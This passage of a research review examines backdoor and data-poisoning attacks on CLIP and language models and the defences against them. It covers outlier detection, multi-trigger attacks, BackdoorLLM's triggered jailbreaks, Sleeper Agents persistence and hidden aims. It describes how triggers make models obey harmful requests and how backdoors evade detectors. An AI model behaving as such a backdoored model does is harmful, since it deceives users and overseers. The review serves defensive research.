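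Removing a tenth of the data did so little harm partly because much of what was removed was useless. Many links in CC3M now lead to a placeholder image saying that the picture is no longer available, still paired with the original caption. These placeholders also get high outlier scores.

The isolation argument should fail when poisoning is common. Huang and colleagues tested this with the patch trigger, in batches of 2,048 images:

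| Poisoning rate | k | k-dist | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 16 | 99.75% | 99.86% |
| 1% | 16 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 5% | 16 | 100.00% | 99.87% |
| 10% | 16 | 95.39% | 63.00% |
| 10% | 256 | 100.00% | 99.99% |

When 10% of the images are poisoned, a batch contains about 205 of them, so all 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image can be poisoned too. The area around the image then looks as dense as the areas around its neighbours. With k at 256, the neighbourhood is larger than the group of poisoned images, so it must include clean images, and the gap around the group is detectable again.

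The good results at 5% are harder to explain, because a batch then has about 100 poisoned images, easily enough to fill a neighbourhood of 16. Presumably the poisoned images are also farther from one another than clean images are, at least for this trigger. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate could use a neighbourhood of 256, since the scores at low rates change little between 16 and 256.

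Huang and colleagues also tested their method against an attacker who controls the training and adds the poisoned images' SLOF scores to the loss, to make the images look less like outliers. Detection improved slightly, from 99.86% to 100%. They argue that the attacker can lower the scores within one batch but can't prepare for every combination of neighbours. They tested only one such attack, with one trigger. It also changed how the model learned, whereas a real data poisoner would have to design better poisoned images.

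### The birthday cakes

Huang and colleagues also ran DAO on CC3M without poisoning it, and looked through the highest-scoring images by hand. Besides the placeholders, they found 798 similar pictures, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." These made up about 0.03% of the dataset, roughly three times the poisoning rate that suffices for a deliberate attack with a patch. The researchers knew of no attacker and suspected that the pictures had become a backdoor by accident.

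To check, they searched for a pattern that would make a CLIP model match any image to the cake caption. The search adjusted the pattern and a mask that sets where the pattern is pasted, while keeping the mask small. On their own model, the recovered pattern worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images. On a public ResNet-50 model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, it worked on 98.92%.

Such a search can find patterns that fool an unpoisoned model, as X-Transfer does. Huang and colleagues therefore ran it twice more with "a photo of great white shark" as the target, and the resulting patterns worked only 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. They take the difference as evidence that the cake is a real backdoor.

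But the comparison isn't fair. The shark searches started from random colours, while the cake search started from a picture of one of the cakes, with the mask covering the whole image. The starting "pattern" was therefore a photo of a birthday cake, which any good CLIP model should match to a caption about a birthday cake. It would be fairer to start the shark search from a photo of a shark, or to run the cake search on a model trained without the 798 pictures, but the paper reports neither test. The OpenCLIP model was also trained on a different dataset, CC12M, while the count of 798 is for CC3M.

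The cakes also differ from a planted backdoor because their caption is accurate. An attacker teaches a model something false, such as that a checkered patch means "banana". Here the model may just have learned one kind of picture very well. The case shows that web data can contain hundreds of near-copies with identical captions, enough to strongly affect a model, and that an outlier detector can find them. It is still unclear whether they gave the model a backdoor, in the sense of a shortcut that overrides the rest of the image.

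### Later attacks and filters

Other researchers have since tested DAO on their own attacks. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on CLIP designed to be hard to detect and remove. DAO found 68% of its poisoned pairs, compared with 73% to 94% for ten older attacks. The comparison gives no false alarm rate for DAO, so those figures are hard to judge. The attack poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 pairs, so missing 32% would leave about 470, or 0.09% of the data, which is still well above the 0.01% that a patch trigger needs.

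Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result in *TraceGuard*, where they compared filters on 19 attacks on image-and-text models. One filter, "Detect-CLIP", appears to be the 2025 method, whose code has a similar name. It caught only 7.4% of the poisoned examples on average. On the patch backdoor it caught 4.8% while removing 4.95% of the clean examples, which is no better than chance.

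This is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 99.86% on the same kind of trigger. One possible reason is that the 2025 method needs a model trained on the poisoned data, whereas TraceGuard is meant to filter data before any such training. An ordinary pretrained CLIP has never learned the trigger, so there is no reason to expect it to group the poisoned images separately. If Li and colleagues used one, the result is weak evidence about the method as Huang and colleagues designed it, but it does show how heavily the method depends on first training a model on the poisoned data.

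TraceGuard uses fixed pretrained encoders. It compares an example's neighbours among the images with its neighbours among the texts, and looks for phrases that recur suspiciously often. It removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples on average, and 5.4% of the clean ones. Scoring how well each caption matches its image is far simpler and did nearly as well on the patch backdoor. It caught 97.4% of the poisoned examples, because a caption about a banana clearly doesn't match an unrelated photo.

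TraceGuard caught 91% of the poisoned examples in one case, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time on a model trained on the remaining data. It also missed the *BadCLIP++* examples at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%, and attacks on web data are easiest at low rates. In another attack, recall fell from 100% to 12.67% when an attacker who knew the method varied the wording of the poisoned texts. TraceGuard also removed 5% to 20% of the examples from datasets with no poison.

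## Backdoors with many triggers and backdoors in language models

Most of the attacks so far planted one trigger with one target. But several attackers can poison the same web data without knowing about one another, and one attacker can use several triggers. In the 2024 paper *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (Huang was third of six authors) put ten published image triggers into the same model to see how they interact. The triggers included a single changed pixel, a checkerboard patch, a photo filter and a slight warping of the whole image.

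### Ten triggers in one model

In parallel poisoning, each trigger gets its own share of the training images. In sequential poisoning, the attackers act one after another, and each continues training the previous attacker's model, much as a user might download and fine-tune a poisoned model. In hybrid poisoning, one attacker blends several triggers into the same image.

For the parallel attack on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues tried three kinds of target. All ten triggers shared one target class, or each poisoned image moved to the next class on the list, or the targets were random. These are the average attack success rates over ten triggers and four networks:

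| Total poisoning rate | One shared target | Next class | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.50% | 88.04% | 86.40% |
| 1% | 82.93% | 38.43% | 65.67% |
| 0.2% | 33.25% | 2.97% | 23.28% |

(The paper's formula for random targets draws a new label for every image. No model could predict such labels on test images, so the high success rates suggest one random target per trigger.)

At a 10% poisoning rate, the triggers barely interfered with one another. On ResNet-18, their average success rate was 97.95% when they shared a model and 97.96% when each had its own, and clean accuracy was nearly the same. At 0.2%, each trigger had only ten images. The strongest one, which computes a different pattern for each image, still succeeded 90.28% of the time when all the triggers had the same target class, though similar triggers aimed at that class may have helped it.

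Sequential poisoning was less reliable because new triggers overwrote old ones. The single-pixel trigger's success rate fell from 91.85% to 40.95% after the next attacker's training, and to 2.48% after the following attacker's. Some triggers also activated each other's backdoors. The checkerboard trigger's success rate had dropped to 45%, but training on the image-specific trigger brought it back to 100%. Li and colleagues suspect that the two triggers have similar pixel patterns.

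The overwriting is harder to explain, because the paper defines this setting so that earlier poisoned images stay in the dataset. The parallel experiments also show that a model can learn all ten triggers at once. Forgetting would make more sense if each stage used only its own poisoned images.

The hybrid attack combined four triggers and succeeded at least 90% of the time. Two of the triggers also worked alone, but less often. By the end of training, the photo filter succeeded 52.86% of the time and the warping 21.37%.

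### When every class has a shortcut

Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, inspects the trained model. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any image to that class. It flags a class whose pattern is unusually small, because a backdoor should let a small pattern send any image to its target class.

When every class is a target, no single class stands out. The AUROC of four detectors, including Neural Cleanse, was nearly 50% lower with next-class targets than with one shared target, and about 40% lower with random targets. The detectors performed well against ten triggers that shared a target, so the number of targets seems to matter more than the number of triggers. One trigger with many targets might also evade them, and testing this would separate the two effects.

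Removing the backdoors was also difficult. Adversarial neuron pruning deletes the neurons that most disturb the model's answers when changed slightly. With 500 clean images, it cut the average success rate from 98.21% to 9.74% for the shared target, but the rate was still 67.54% for next-class targets and 79.12% for random ones. It also lowered clean accuracy by almost 9 points in the shared-target case. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues used unlearning to expose the backdoors and then applied a removal method. This brought success rates to 3% or less and kept clean accuracy above 90%, so combining defences looks more promising than using any single one.

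### Four routes into a language model

A backdoor can make a language model write anything, not just give a wrong label as an image classifier would. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares eight backdoor attacks on language models, including a text version of the multi-trigger attack. Yige Li of Singapore Management University is the first of the paper's five authors, and Huang is the second. They presented the benchmark in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

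It also won one of three $50,000 first prizes in SafeBench, a contest for safety benchmarks that drew nearly 100 submissions, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. The paper mistakenly calls the contest "SafetyBench".

For poisoned data, the training objective has two terms:

minimize over θ: average of [ loss(model θ, clean prompt, normal response) + λ × loss(model θ, prompt with trigger, attacker's response) ]

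The first term keeps the model's behaviour normal, and the second teaches it the backdoor. Without the first term, the model might learn to misbehave on every prompt. λ sets the balance between the two terms. An attacker who can only supply data can't change λ, but can change the number of poisoned examples.

The other three routes need different access:

| Route | What the attacker must control | Change left in the weights? |
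|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Some of the training examples | Yes |
| Edited weights | The model's weights | Yes |
| Steered internal states | The model while it runs | No |
| Tampered reasoning examples | Worked examples in the prompt | No |

Weight editing changes selected weights directly to tie a trigger to an output, and needs only about 15 examples. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal representation while it writes. Tampered reasoning examples are solved problems shown to the model with a false extra step, which it may copy.

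The last two attacks fit the definition of a backdoor only loosely. They don't change the model's weights, so a scan of the weights would find nothing, and restoring the original prompt or software removes the attack. In steering, the added numbers act as the trigger, so the user's text need not contain one.

### The rate without the trigger

A high success rate means little without the rate for the same prompts minus the trigger. In jailbreaking, the attacker wants the model to answer harmful requests that it should refuse. These are the average success rates for five data poisoning attacks:

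| Model | Original model, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 21.05% | 33.26% | 84.24% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 10.53% | 10.34% | 89.83% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 34.12% | 36.00% | 84.39% |
| Mistral-7B | 84.47% | 57.63% | 88.88% |

The last column hardly varies, but the attacks affected the two models very differently. After the attack, LLaMA-2-13B usually refuses harmful requests but almost always obeys them when the trigger is present. Mistral-7B already obeyed most harmful requests before the attack, and an attacker gains little by adding a trigger to a model that already complies. The training mainly taught Mistral-7B to refuse more often when the trigger is absent, because half of the examples were harmful requests with refusals.

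That training set had 400 poisoned and 400 clean examples, a far higher poisoning rate than in the CLIP attacks, but the absolute number of poisoned examples is small. A single-word trigger succeeded 87.88% of the time with 400 poisoned examples and still succeeded 82.71% of the time with 100.

How well a trigger works also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. A trigger that mentions a year worked in 79% to 93% of jailbreaking tests on these four models, but in only 5% to 13% of tests where the attacker wanted to change the sentiment of the model's answers. Li and colleagues suggest that numbers aren't distinctive enough to make good triggers, but this doesn't explain why the same trigger worked so well for jailbreaking.

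### Does size protect a model?

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models resist weight editing better. With no worked examples in the prompt, an attack meant to make models misjudge film reviews succeeded 99.54% of the time on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, 88.57% on LLaMA-2-7B and 60.69% on LLaMA-3-8B. LLaMA-3-8B already gave the attacker's answer 48.07% of the time without the trigger, so the edit added less than 13 percentage points.

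The evidence for a size effect is weak, because the models also differ in family and training. The two LLaMA models are almost the same size, but their scores are 28 points apart. Their order reverses when the prompt includes worked examples, where the older model scores 65.46% and the newer one 71.12%. The original attack was also designed around GPT-2, so its settings may suit other models less well.

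The opposite claim, that larger models are more open to tampered reasoning, has better support. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the false step multiplies the correct answer by a constant. The attack succeeds fully only if the model gives exactly that wrong answer, so it must first solve the problem. A weak model may fail to reach the attacker's answer just because it is bad at maths. Dividing the success rate by the model's normal accuracy roughly corrects for this:

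| Model | Normal accuracy | Exact wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 21.2% | 8.6% | 0.41 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 34.0% | 15.8% | 0.46 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 50.0% | 38.7% | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 51.9% | 44.8% | 0.86 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 88.5% | 84.4% | 0.95 |

The trend still holds after the correction, at least on this task. But the attack also made the small models get almost every maths problem wrong. LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy fell to 1.9% and LLaMA-3-70B's to 0.9%. The larger model was easier to steer to a particular wrong answer.

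On other tasks, the larger model was sometimes less vulnerable. On a set of commonsense questions, the attack made LLaMA-2-13B give the exact target answer 60.9% of the time, compared with 9.3% for LLaMA-2-70B. On a letter-reversing task, LLaMA-3-70B was slightly less vulnerable than LLaMA-3-8B. Li and colleagues ran the 70B models at reduced numerical precision, which may have affected their scores.

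### Defences, and a misprinted column

Li and colleagues tested seven defences against data poisoning. One used GPT-4 to look for prompts with triggers, and it struggled. The other six acted on LLaMA-2-7B or on the text it generated. In the refusal attack, the trigger makes the model turn down harmless requests. The average success rates with the trigger were:

| Defence | Refusal | Jailbreaking |
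|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09% | 84.24% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 37.99% | 83.82% |
| Lower-precision weights | 81.50% | 83.03% |
| Pruning half the weights | 27.20% | 85.66% |
| Adjusting the randomness of the output | 18.05% | 83.57% |
| CROW | 4.66% | 85.62% |
| CleanGen | 0.09% | 42.22% |

CROW fine-tunes the model to keep its internal representations consistent from layer to layer. CleanGen compares the suspect model's word choices with those of a reference model, and replaces words to which the suspect model gives a much higher probability than the reference model does.

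The undefended jailbreaking figure above, 84.24%, comes from the paper's main results. In the version that Li and colleagues posted in May 2025, the defence table instead gives 96.14%. That appears to be a copying error, since all five figures in the column match those for a different attack, sentiment misclassification, on the same model. The text also remarks that some defences made jailbreaking worse, which is true only against the lower figures. (The main results contain another slip. They give the average for refusal as 92.09%, but the five scores average 84.09%.)

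The error makes the defences look better than they were. All six appear to cut jailbreaking by at least 10 points from a baseline of 96.14%, but five of them have almost no effect when the baseline is 84.24%.

CleanGen did better than its 42.22% suggests. The backdoored model obeyed about 33% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so a perfect backdoor defence would not bring the rate to zero. If CleanGen had little effect on prompts without the trigger, which the table does not report, it removed roughly four fifths of the gap between the model's rates with and without the trigger.

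Triggered refusals are easier to block because the attacker's chosen response is nearly always the same sentence. Answers to harmful requests vary, so there is no fixed text to detect. Li and colleagues also suspect that further fine-tuning can weaken the model's safety training. A defence that works against triggered refusals may therefore do little against the more dangerous attack, in which the trigger makes the model answer harmful requests.

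### Newer models and newer tests

These models are old, but the basic attack also works on newer ones. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes backdoors in small models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and OLMo-3 families. A one-token trigger stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and most showed no sign of this behaviour without the trigger. The backdoor also worked on sets of harmful requests that were not in the training data.

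An attacker can put triggers in images as well as text if the model accepts both. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), from the same three universities as BackdoorLLM, tests 12 attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With about 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, text triggers caused refusals at least 99.9% of the time, while a small image patch caused them 0% of the time on LLaVA and 5.2% on Qwen. With 5% of the data poisoned, the patch's success rate on LLaVA rose to 99.3%.

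When the attack paired a text trigger with an image trigger, the models mostly learned to respond to the text. In attacks meant to make the model refuse, the text trigger alone worked almost every time, while the image trigger alone never worked. A defender who checks only the images could therefore miss the text trigger. The benchmark does not test any defences.

Detection remains unreliable. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) varied how they planted backdoors and found that the success of detectors with high scores on standard benchmarks depends heavily on how the attacker trained the model. A good benchmark score may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector finds backdoors made by someone else.

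IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, reached a similar view after a multi-year programme. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report that statistical checks of the weights work best on small models and degrade badly on large ones. Searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, but it needs much more computation, and language models have too many possible inputs for traditional searches. The researchers call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain that nothing is left.

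### Backdoors as controls

A model's owner can use the same training deliberately. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026; Huang was fifth of nine authors) put triggers in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's text. The triggers switched on refusals of harmful requests, a writing style, privileged access or a signature identifying the model. On four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the intended behaviour appeared 97% of the time with the trigger and less than 2% of the time without it.

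The controls often survived further training on general instructions but could weaken after training on code. They could also interfere with one another, as the image triggers did. When Gemma-2-9B had all four controls, the access control became much less reliable, but all four still worked in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The claim that this doesn't reduce the models' abilities has weaker support. On one of the five ability tests, every modified model scored exactly 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no question, so the test could hardly reveal any loss. A plain instruction to refuse harmful requests might also do much of what the safety trigger does, and comparing the two would show what the training adds. A secret trigger is also a weak form of access control, since anyone who learns it and can edit the system prompt gets access.

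### Planted backdoors and hidden aims

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write harmful code when the prompt indicated a particular year. The behaviour survived two standard forms of safety training, fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback. This mattered because it showed that developers can't assume ordinary safety training will remove a backdoor.

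BackdoorLLM uses the kind of trigger used in *Sleeper Agents* but not its full training process. Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples cut triggered refusals from 54.91% to 8.50%, but jailbreaking with the same trigger rose from 82.83% to 85.19%. Persistence therefore depends on the behaviour and the training, and a trigger from *Sleeper Agents* does not by itself make a backdoor hard to remove.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the bad behaviour and trained the model to show it. They did not test whether a model would develop a hidden aim of its own during ordinary training. Such an aim might have no fixed trigger, and a developer would have no list of poisoned examples to test a detector on. It might also affect many kinds of behaviour, while most planted backdoors produce only the one the attacker chose.

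Some unwanted behaviour does arise without an attacker. Reese and colleagues found that models can learn "natural" trojans from patterns in ordinary data, such as a link between cows and grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit them. The birthday cakes in CC3M may be a similar case. But such a false association is much simpler than a hidden aim, which would require the model to pursue an outcome across different situations.
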